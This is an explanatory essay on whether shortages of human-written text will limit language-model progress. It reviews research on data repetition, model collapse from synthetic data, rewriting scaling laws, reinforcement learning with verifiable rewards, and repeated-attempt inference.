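Repeating only the very best text can produce a worse model, though. The researchers ranked web documents by quality and compared several cut-offs. After training on 30 billion tokens, a model that drew on the top 10% of documents had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for one that repeated the top 1% (lower is better). A developer that keeps filtering more strictly may therefore be left with too little text.

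These results make a shortage of text in one language or subject easier to manage. They help less with a general shortage, because the method requires new text to mix in.

### Three regimes

It is useful to know which input is holding a model back. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, distinguish three regimes for a model of a given size:

- In the compute-bound regime, more passes over the existing text, or over paraphrases of it, still lower the loss.
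- In the data-bound regime, repetition has given nearly all it can, and only new text helps.
- In the model-bound regime, the model has learned about as much as its size allows, and only more parameters help.

A data wall would mean that frontier developers were data-bound, with no new text to train on and no other way to improve their models. A developer that has trained once on every available page is still compute-bound if a second pass would improve the model.

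Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, using over 250,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Their formula resembles Muennighoff's, but R*, the most that extra passes can be worth, is not constant. It shrinks as the model grows and as the amount of text per parameter grows. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, they estimate that R* is about 19 times the original text for a model with 14 million parameters and about 4 times for one with 600 million. The larger model would get 90% of the possible benefit from about nine extra passes, and further passes would add little. Extending the fit to larger models, the researchers conclude that four passes are right only at around 3 billion parameters and that bigger models should use fewer.

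Chai and Xiong disagree with Qin and colleagues. In their experiments, repeated tokens became more valuable as training per parameter increased, and model size hardly mattered at a given amount of training per parameter. They suspect the difference comes from Qin and colleagues' formula, which infers the value of a repeated token from the loss. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fitted loss produces a large error in that value. Chai and Xiong used a more direct method, comparing each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text. But they used no weight decay, so their numbers may not apply to models trained with it.

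### How far a fixed stock stretches

The next table converts the measured gains into time, using the two training-set growth rates from the forecasts of when text will run out.

| Method | Worth, in distinct text | Compute | Delay at 2.4-fold growth a year | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 3.7 times | 4 times a single pass | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| Strong weight decay, large model | 2.1 times | about 1,100 times an efficient single pass | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
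| Ensemble of five such models | 3.75 times | about 10 times the row above | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Hidden input tokens | 1.3 times | about twice as much per step | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain like the one in the first row. The gains from weight decay and ensembles could add to that gain, because Kim and colleagues compared them with a method that already repeats the text. The gain in the last row is in addition to the gain from strong weight decay.

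These runs need enormous amounts of compute because the models are so large relative to their training text. The usual efficient model size for 200 million tokens is 10 million parameters, but Kim and colleagues used 1.4 billion parameters and eight passes over the text. The same set-up with 30 trillion tokens would need a model with about 210 trillion parameters. If the compute used for the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could do such a run a little over four years after they could train a model of the usual efficient size on one pass over the same text. They could get part of the gain sooner with smaller models.

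All of this assumes the results hold at a much larger scale. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model was 45 times smaller than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the newer studies also measure mainly the models' loss, with only a few simple tests of ability.

The two newest formulas disagree widely about how much repetition would help a model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion distinct tokens of training text. Such a model is well over a thousand times as large as any used to fit either formula. By Qin and colleagues' formula, extra passes, however many, would help no more than adding new text about a sixth the size of the original. By Chai and Xiong's, ten extra passes would help as much as adding new text about five times the size of the original.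 If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, repetition would delay a shortage by two months under the first formula and two years under the second.

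## Whether synthetic text can replace human text

If companies could generate text as good as human writing, the finite stock of human text would hardly matter, because they could produce as much as they were willing to pay for. The fourth premise of the data wall argument is that they cannot. Anthropic says it already trains Claude partly on data that it generates itself, so synthetic text must be good for something. How good it is depends on how a developer makes it, and people use the term for at least four things:

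- Unfiltered output is text that a model wrote and that enters the next model's training set without any selection. This happens when a developer copies web pages that people produced with ChatGPT.
- A rewrite is a new version of a human document, such as a rambling web page that a model has turned into an encyclopaedia entry.
- Text from a stronger model passes on some of what that model learned to a weaker one.
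- Checked answers are solutions that a model wrote and that then passed an automatic test.

Unfiltered output contains only what the first model had already learned, plus its mistakes. A rewrite can carry over whatever the human document contained. A stronger model may have trained on data that the weaker one never saw, but a company building the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. A check adds information because it separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model solves a kind of problem in 30% of attempts, and the check passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 90% of the answers that pass are correct. The next model therefore trains on much better material than the first one typically writes.

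The best-known warnings about synthetic data concern unfiltered output.

### How models collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. In early collapse, the models lose rare material, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is much less varied. The researchers name three causes: each generation trains on only a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure is imperfect. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse.

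A bell curve shows how. Let the human data be numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1.

1. Draw 100 numbers from the curve.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these 100 numbers most probable.
3. Throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean sits slightly closer to the numbers than the true mean does, so on average the variance comes out 1% too small. The errors multiply:

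expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/100)^k

The variance falls to 99% of its original value after one generation, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. At the start, about one number in 22 was more than two standard deviations from the centre. After a hundred generations, only about one in a thousand would be that far out, measured in the original standard deviation, if the centre stayed in place. But the centre also moves, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from. After a hundred generations it has typically moved by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

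Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias. Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for this corrected fit, and the curve still collapses. Its expected variance stays at 1, but only because a few runs have a very large variance. In a typical run, the variance shrinks by about 1% a generation and eventually approaches zero.

With a million numbers per generation, the expected loss would be only one part in a million each time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse can be prevented if the samples grow fast enough from one generation to the next, and that biased fits need faster growth. Language models train on trillions of tokens, but even a sample that large contains few examples of anything rare. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model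 that learns only from a sample without the fact cannot pass it on.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and then fine-tuned each new generation on the previous one's continuations. When they kept none of the human text, the models got noticeably worse at predicting the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text for each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

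The experiment was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the software wrote each continuation by searching for highly probable text, which removes unusual phrasing before any training. The researchers warned about "indiscriminate use" of synthetic data but did not claim that all of it is harmful. They concluded that developers must keep access to the original human data.

### When the human text stays in the training set

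Developers would not normally delete their human text before training the next model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the previous training data with each generation's output against adding that output to all the earlier data, including the original text. They trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The loss rose from generation to generation when new output replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

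The accumulating models also had more data, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore gave other models equally large datasets of entirely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler model that fits a straight line to data. Each generation learns from the previous one's labels, with fresh random noise added. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

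| Generation | Output replaces the old data | Same, but the synthetic dataset grows each time | Output is added to the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If a model's output replaces the old data, each generation adds the full amount of noise. If data accumulates, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the training set, and its noise adds only a hundredth as much to the total because the error is squared. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Replacing the data doubles the error in the second generation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a precedent from ordinary statistics, a 2020 result that an estimate based on synthetic data has twice the variance of one based on the real data.

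Keeping the human text limits how large the error can grow, but the added synthetic text does not improve the model. In the last column, the hundredth-generation model has a hundred times as much data as the first and a larger error. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's. The lack of improvement matters more to the data wall argument than the upper limit on error, because a developer short of text needs additional data that makes the model better.

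The language experiment was also an easy test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language of a small child, so there were few rare facts to lose. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The models still produced varied faces but stopped generating details such as glasses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) similarly finds, using a statistical model of language, that training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, and that when real data is included, the outcome depends on how much synthetic data is mixed in.

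### Can one per cent be too much?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data is not enough. They consider a single round of training in which the dataset grows while the synthetic share stays the same. In the simplest case of their theory, also a linear regression, the error is approximately:

error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. Adding examples shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the error levels off at p² × c². The paper's widely quoted claim that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause collapse is based on this result.

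The claim is correct but easy to misread. At a share of 1%, the floor is a ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1, the floor equals the first term only when there are 10,000 examples for each quantity to be estimated. At a share of 50%, the floor is a quarter of c², so it would matter with far fewer examples.

The theory also defines synthetic data unusually broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By this definition, forum posts written by people would be "synthetic" for a model tested on scientific papers. Developers routinely mix such data into training, and it helps. The floor comes from a mismatch that never shrinks, so the result is weak evidence about text that a developer has made more similar to what the model will need.

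Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on language with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, again using simple stories that a model had written. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more training. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually, based on theory rather than the test results. Larger models trained only on synthetic stories did better than smaller ones at first, but worse after about 30 billion tokens, when they had trained for longer on the same limited material.

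They noted that nobody had yet rigorously studied how well filtering prevents collapse. Researchers have since studied this, for instance in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). But if a model never solves a certain kind of problem, filtering for correctness leaves no answers to it for the next generation to learn from.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob's findings are compatible, because error can stay bounded over many generations and still stop falling as the dataset grows. The two sides appear to disagree more than they do because they use "collapse" to mean different things.

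In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Definitions include a catastrophic rise in the loss, any rise in the loss, rare data disappearing, and models producing things that would never occur in the original data. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same chart supported their view that accumulating data avoids collapse.

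The same confusion can occur within a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an early version of Shumailov's study, the language models' uncertainty rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The later models were clearly worse than the first, but they did not keep getting worse.

They conclude that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. Two of the four, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so those two were not neutral. All four do take the loss of rare data seriously. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) describes it as a particular threat to communities whose languages have little written material, where machine-written text can outweigh human text much sooner. It also discusses the opposite view, that some collapse could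 be useful if it removes false or biased material.

The definition most relevant to a data shortage is a change in the scaling law, because a developer wants to know how much an extra synthetic token lowers the loss compared with an extra human one. Developers can measure this in pretraining.

### Mixtures in pretraining

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. It reports that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but doesn't lead to better final performance than real data. Synthetic data has a better record in post-training, where developers use it to teach models to follow instructions, reason and handle long inputs.

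Kang, Ardalani and colleagues reported the speed-up in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), after training over a thousand models at Meta with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write original textbook chapters, taking only the topics from the web.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
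|---|---|
| One third rewrites, two thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Rewrites only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

Rewrites of human documents therefore did better than text a model wrote from scratch, and both worked better when mixed with human text. The results contradict the idea that synthetic text always does harm, at least over one round of training. The synthetic text did use a slightly narrower vocabulary, as the theory of collapse would suggest, but its benefits outweighed this. Using a stronger model to do the rewriting helped only up to a point. Rewrites by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat those by a 3-billion one, but those by a 70-billion one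 were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

The best share of rewrites was about 30%. This is a rough figure, because the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

Kang and colleagues do not quite support Stanford HAI's remark about final performance. Their fitted formula predicts that, with unlimited parameters and data, every mixture would reach a lower loss than web text alone. But this is a long extrapolation, and the comparison was with unfiltered web text. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, but ordinary filtering does some of that too, so a developer that already filters its data carefully should expect less than a five- to tenfold gain.

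Stanford HAI also points to SynthLLM, a family of models that did well with synthetic data but trailed the leading models. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that their gains on mathematics began to level off at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 123 billion parameters wrote the synthetic text, and the models trained on it had at most 8 billion. This is good evidence that a large model can teach a small one, but it doesn't show which model could teach a frontier model.

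### What rewriting costs, and how much of it to use

Generating text takes compute that a developer could have spent on training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this cost and ask what share of the training tokens should be rewrites. Their formula for the loss is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

The first two terms come from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with N parameters and D training tokens. F is a penalty for repeating human text, based on the one that Lovelace and colleagues proposed, and it is zero when nothing repeats. The new term, E(R), replaces the fixed floor of the older law with one that depends on the share of rewrites, R:

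E(R) = E₀ − λ₁ × log(1 − (1 − ρ₁) × R) − λ₂ × log(ρ₂ + (1 − ρ₂) × R)

Everything except R is a fitted constant. The first logarithm raises the loss as R grows, because rewrites leave out some of what human text contains. One can read ρ₁ as the fraction of that content they preserve. The second logarithm lowers the loss as R grows, because rewrites also contain things that are scarce in the original text, such as clear explanations. The best share of rewrites is usually somewhere between none and all, since training on only one kind of text misses what the other offers.

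The total compute, with a rewriter of M parameters, is:

compute = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

The rewriting model uses two operations per parameter to read each token and two more to write one. If it has as many parameters as the model being trained, using a rewritten token takes two thirds more computation than using a human one. If the rewriting model has 1.7 billion parameters and the new model has 22 billion, the increase is only about 5%. This is one reason rewriting becomes more attractive as training runs get larger.

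In their first set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of human text from educational web pages. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten such pages as tutorials, tables, lists of frequent questions and mathematical explanations. The researchers fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict the results of much larger ones. For general text, the estimated best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². They then trained models with 22 billion parameters at 10²² operations, 33 times the largest run used for the fit. Of the four shares tested (0%, 32%, 50% and 100%), 32% gave the lowest loss, which was within 1.1% of the prediction.

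In earlier work, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis used results from models with up to 600 million parameters to project that paraphrases would stop helping above about 7 billion parameters. But at 22 billion, the model trained with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than the one trained on human text alone (0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061).

The best share of rewritten text also depends heavily on the subject. The formula levels off at 32% for general text, however much compute is added, but reaches 100% for mathematics and code. Replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to SmolLM2's training on specialised collections of mathematics and code, which were better than the educational web pages, so its rewrites brought in outside knowledge. In these subjects, the experiment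 partly measured the benefit of learning from a model trained on better data.

### Can a model surpass its rewriter?

Rewriting would be of little use at the frontier if a model could never become better than the one that wrote its training text. Roberts and colleagues compared their 22-billion-parameter model with SmolLM2 on 16 sources of text. Their model had the lower loss on 10 of them with about a tenth of the training compute, but its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.983 against 0.972.

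Beating SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources shows that a model can outperform the one that rewrote its training text, but the new model's size and the human text in its training mixture explain part of the result. The new model had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2. By the paper's figures, the model trained only on human text beat SmolLM2 on six of the sources, so the rewrites account for at most four more wins, all by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

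A second set of experiments is more relevant to a shortage of human text. The researchers had only 5 billion tokens of it and no capable outside model to do all the rewriting. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text. They then used 1,000 example documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Finally, they trained a new model on a mixture of the human text and the rewriter's versions of it.

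At every model size, some mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best result from human text alone, however often the human text was repeated. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on repeated human text, its loss began to rise once the compute budget exceeded three passes. The best share of rewrites grew from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code from the start, but with general question answering only at budgets above six passes.

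These rewrites could add few facts to the original 5 billion tokens, yet they still helped, probably because varying the wording makes a text harder to memorise, as hiding tokens does. Rewriting uses extra compute to get more out of text a developer already has.

The gains were still growing at the end of the experiment, but slowly. The largest model's best loss fell by about 0.4% from 21 to 24 passes' worth of compute. Rewriting helped less when the source was another, stronger collection of web text.

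All of these runs were far smaller than those used to train frontier models. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3,800 times as many operations as the 22-billion-parameter run. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now more than 100,000 times larger than that run. The 22-billion-parameter models also trained on little text for their size. The formula for training compute implies about 75 billion tokens, or between three and four per parameter, compared with nearly 40 for Llama 3.1. Roberts and colleagues have shown that small runs can be used to predict a run 33 times larger, but nobody outside the companies has shown that their formula holds for the largest models.

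### Machine-written text on the web

Developers can choose how much rewritten text to use, but they have less control over what other people publish. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimates that AI has written slightly more than half of new articles on the web since January 2025. Stanford HAI gives a figure of 51.7% for newly published online content in general.

Any such estimate depends on software that guesses whether a text is machine-written. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of human articles and missed no AI-written ones, a measured 51.7% would mean a true share of 46%. If it flagged no human articles but missed 30% of the AI-written ones, the true share would be 74%. A split into human and AI also can't describe an article that a person drafted and a model edited. Counting articles gives a page that nobody reads the same weight as a careful report, and it leaves out much of what developers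 want most, such as books, code and scientific papers.

Even if models write half of new articles, their share of the whole web is much smaller. If the stock of text grows 7% a year, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022, and models write half of the new text, machine-written text would make up about 14% of the total after five years. AI writing could make the web grow faster than that, but the older human pages would still exist, in archives if not online. This is much closer to Gerstgrasser's accumulating data than to Shumailov's main experiment, in which the original text disappeared.

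The simplest way to filter out AI-written text is by date. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023, when there was little AI-written text. This works well for material that does not go out of date, and it gives an advantage to companies that collected web pages early, as Shumailov and colleagues foresaw. But it also excludes pages about anything that has happened since. To learn about the events of 2026, a model needs pages written in 2026, and its developer must decide which of those to trust.

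A developer can remove duplicates and low-quality text from recent pages without determining who wrote them. A clear and accurate article is useful even if a model produced it. Errors that many AI-written pages repeat in different words are harder to remove. A filter for duplicates will not catch them, and a filter for good style may rank those pages above a clumsy human page that has the facts right. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies could share information about which text their models generated, which would help developers identify the text's origin but not judge its accuracy.

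### What only human text can supply

The fourth premise is right that a model cannot generate text containing facts that are in neither the model nor its sources. Rewriting a news archive does not add news from the following year, and paraphrasing cannot recover a dialect or craft technique that was too rare for the model to learn. For general text, even the experiments most favourable to synthetic data used about two thirds human writing when enough was available.

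But the data wall argument holds only if a developer with a fixed stock of human writing gains almost nothing from synthetic text, and the experiments suggest otherwise. If mixtures did allow models to reach the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the text, they would postpone a shortage by 1.8 to 2.6 years, assuming training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. The delay would probably be shorter with well-filtered text. Part of it would also overlap with the gains from repetition, since both get more out of the same documents.

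Models depend less on human text in mathematics and programming, because a model can write a new proof or program and software can confirm that it works. No such check exists for most of what people write about, such as local history or the taste of food, so models still depend on what people have recorded about those subjects.

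## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as other sources of progress

Much of the progress in many leading models since late 2024 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and from using more inference compute for each answer. Both methods use little new human text, which counts against the fifth premise of the data wall argument, that only more human text can keep models improving. How far these methods can go is still an open question.

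### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Take the question of how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. One round of reinforcement learning on this problem goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 400. Suppose that four solutions are right. Several others give 301, because they subtract the multiples of 10 twice, once as even numbers and once as multiples of 5.
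3. Each right solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The software subtracts the group's average, 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for the right solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones.
4. The software changes the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

The reward applies to a whole solution, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more probable. Over thousands of problems, the steps that tend to lead to correct answers gain the most probability.

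Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write solutions, because the model generates its own attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model generated about 1.6 million attempts in 200 training steps, each attempt up to 16,384 tokens long. If the problems average 100 tokens each, they total about 5 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 30-trillion-token pretraining set.

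Developers can instead run short of suitable problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every solution gets a zero in step 3 and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will succeed at least once in only 1.6% of groups of 16. Easy problems waste computation too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by permanently dropping every problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. So as a model improves, its developer has to keep finding harder problems whose solutions can be reliably checked.

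There is no such check for whether a history book is fair or a research idea is worth a year's work. Where a check does exist, it can reward the wrong thing, such as a lucky guess. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by hand. One model had used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it solved.

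### Does the training add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues are better known for arguing that this kind of training adds no new reasoning ability. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if at least one attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original "base" models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

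If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula shows how a model can improve in some ways while getting worse in others. Suppose training raises p on an easy problem and lowers it on a hard one.

| | Easy problem, p | Hard problem, p | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 1,024 attempts |
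|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 70% |

In a test on only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but does not take it beyond the base model's limits. If so, its gains ultimately depend on pretraining, and therefore on text.

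Even on this view, models are still some way from those limits. For all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's with 256 attempts. Closing that gap would make models much more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt.

Others replied that the training runs had been too short. The 2025 project ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on varied reasoning tasks, and its developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues had left open whether larger runs would change their result.

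Experiments by Cheng and colleagues largely reconcile the two sides. After training on mathematics, most of their comparisons matched Yue's pattern, with models solving more problems in one attempt but fewer in 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The training data also mattered, as adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

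They also used a language model to sort the solutions by strategy. In samples of equal size, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained ones used a much faster search. These differences are weaker evidence of new strategies than they seem, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

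Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can explain both the gains and the losses. If a model used a strategy in one attempt in 10,000 and now uses it in one in two, the strategy is effectively new. The distinction between new and amplified strategies matters more for forecasts, because a method that can only amplify strategies learned in pretraining will eventually have none left to amplify. Yue and colleagues tested openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions.

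### A curve that levels off

Developers also want to know how much more they would gain from a longer run. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 processor-hours on this question and fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at C_mid. Tripling the compute raises this to 50%, a second tripling to 56%, and a third to only 58.6%.

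The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. They measured performance on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection, so the test covers only familiar kinds of problem.

The ceiling is specific to one model and one way of training it. In an early version of the method, using more precise arithmetic for the model's last calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Every such curve must eventually flatten, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the problems. To improve further, a developer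 then needs a better method, a larger model or harder problems. A larger model brings back some of the demand for pretraining text.

Cheng and colleagues found it hard to tell from early results whether a run would level off, because an S-shaped curve and a steady rise with each doubling of compute fitted their data about equally well. When they trained for longer, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

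Toby Ord objects that gains from reinforcement learning require very large increases in compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. On a mathematics contest, four tenfold increases in training compute raised the scores of OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88%.

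Such increases were practical because developers began by using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have multiplied that new total by about 3.5. According to Ord, increases like those of 2025 will soon be impractical, and most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

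Epoch AI replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since o1 and o3. The efficiency gain is plausible, because Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling just by combining known techniques. Ord's ratio describes one company's early models on one contest, so it is a poor guide to exactly how much compute the next gain will take. His point about the low starting level doesn't depend on the ratio.

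Training a model on checkable problems, such as mathematics, also doesn't reliably improve it at other tasks, such as giving legal advice. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better where the other got worse.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A finished model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer, which raises p on some problems, or to make many separate attempts, which leaves p unchanged but gives the model more chances to succeed. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to problems of different difficulty.

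| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for the hardest problems. If the model lacks a necessary fact or idea and never produces it by chance, a million attempts will fail just as one would. An average success rate can hide such problems. A model that averages 1% on a test might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. With 100 attempts at each problem, it would solve 63% of the test in the first case and still 1% in the second.

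Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the right answer. If the answer is a program with good tests, software can do this. Without a check, one option is to take the most frequent answer, but if 10% of attempts are right and 30% share the same mistake, more attempts make choosing the wrong answer more likely. An imperfect check also fails on hard problems. If it passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 2% of the answers that pass are right.

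Repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns. If a test has ten problems that the model solves once in ten attempts, ten that it solves once in a hundred, ten that it solves once in a thousand, and so on, then each tenfold increase in attempts takes ten times the compute and adds roughly ten solved problems.

### Large teams of agents

In 2026, developers began to run thousands of agents on a problem at once and let them exchange results. In an October essay, Naam argues that this makes AI faster at solving many problems but adds little to its ability to solve harder ones. The experiments he collected suggest that each time the number of agents is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is at best equal to the previous one and often smaller. He admits that there are few such experiments and that better ways of dividing up work could change these results.

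Naam disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers would set off runaway progress. One 2026 paper he discusses, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, assumes that doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the starting level stays the same. A thousand times as many researchers would then speed up progress about 14,000-fold. Naam contrasts such assumptions with OpenAI's records, in which tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This comparison is limited evidence against the assumptions, because experiments need processors as well as ideas, and counting experiments doesn't measure how good they were.

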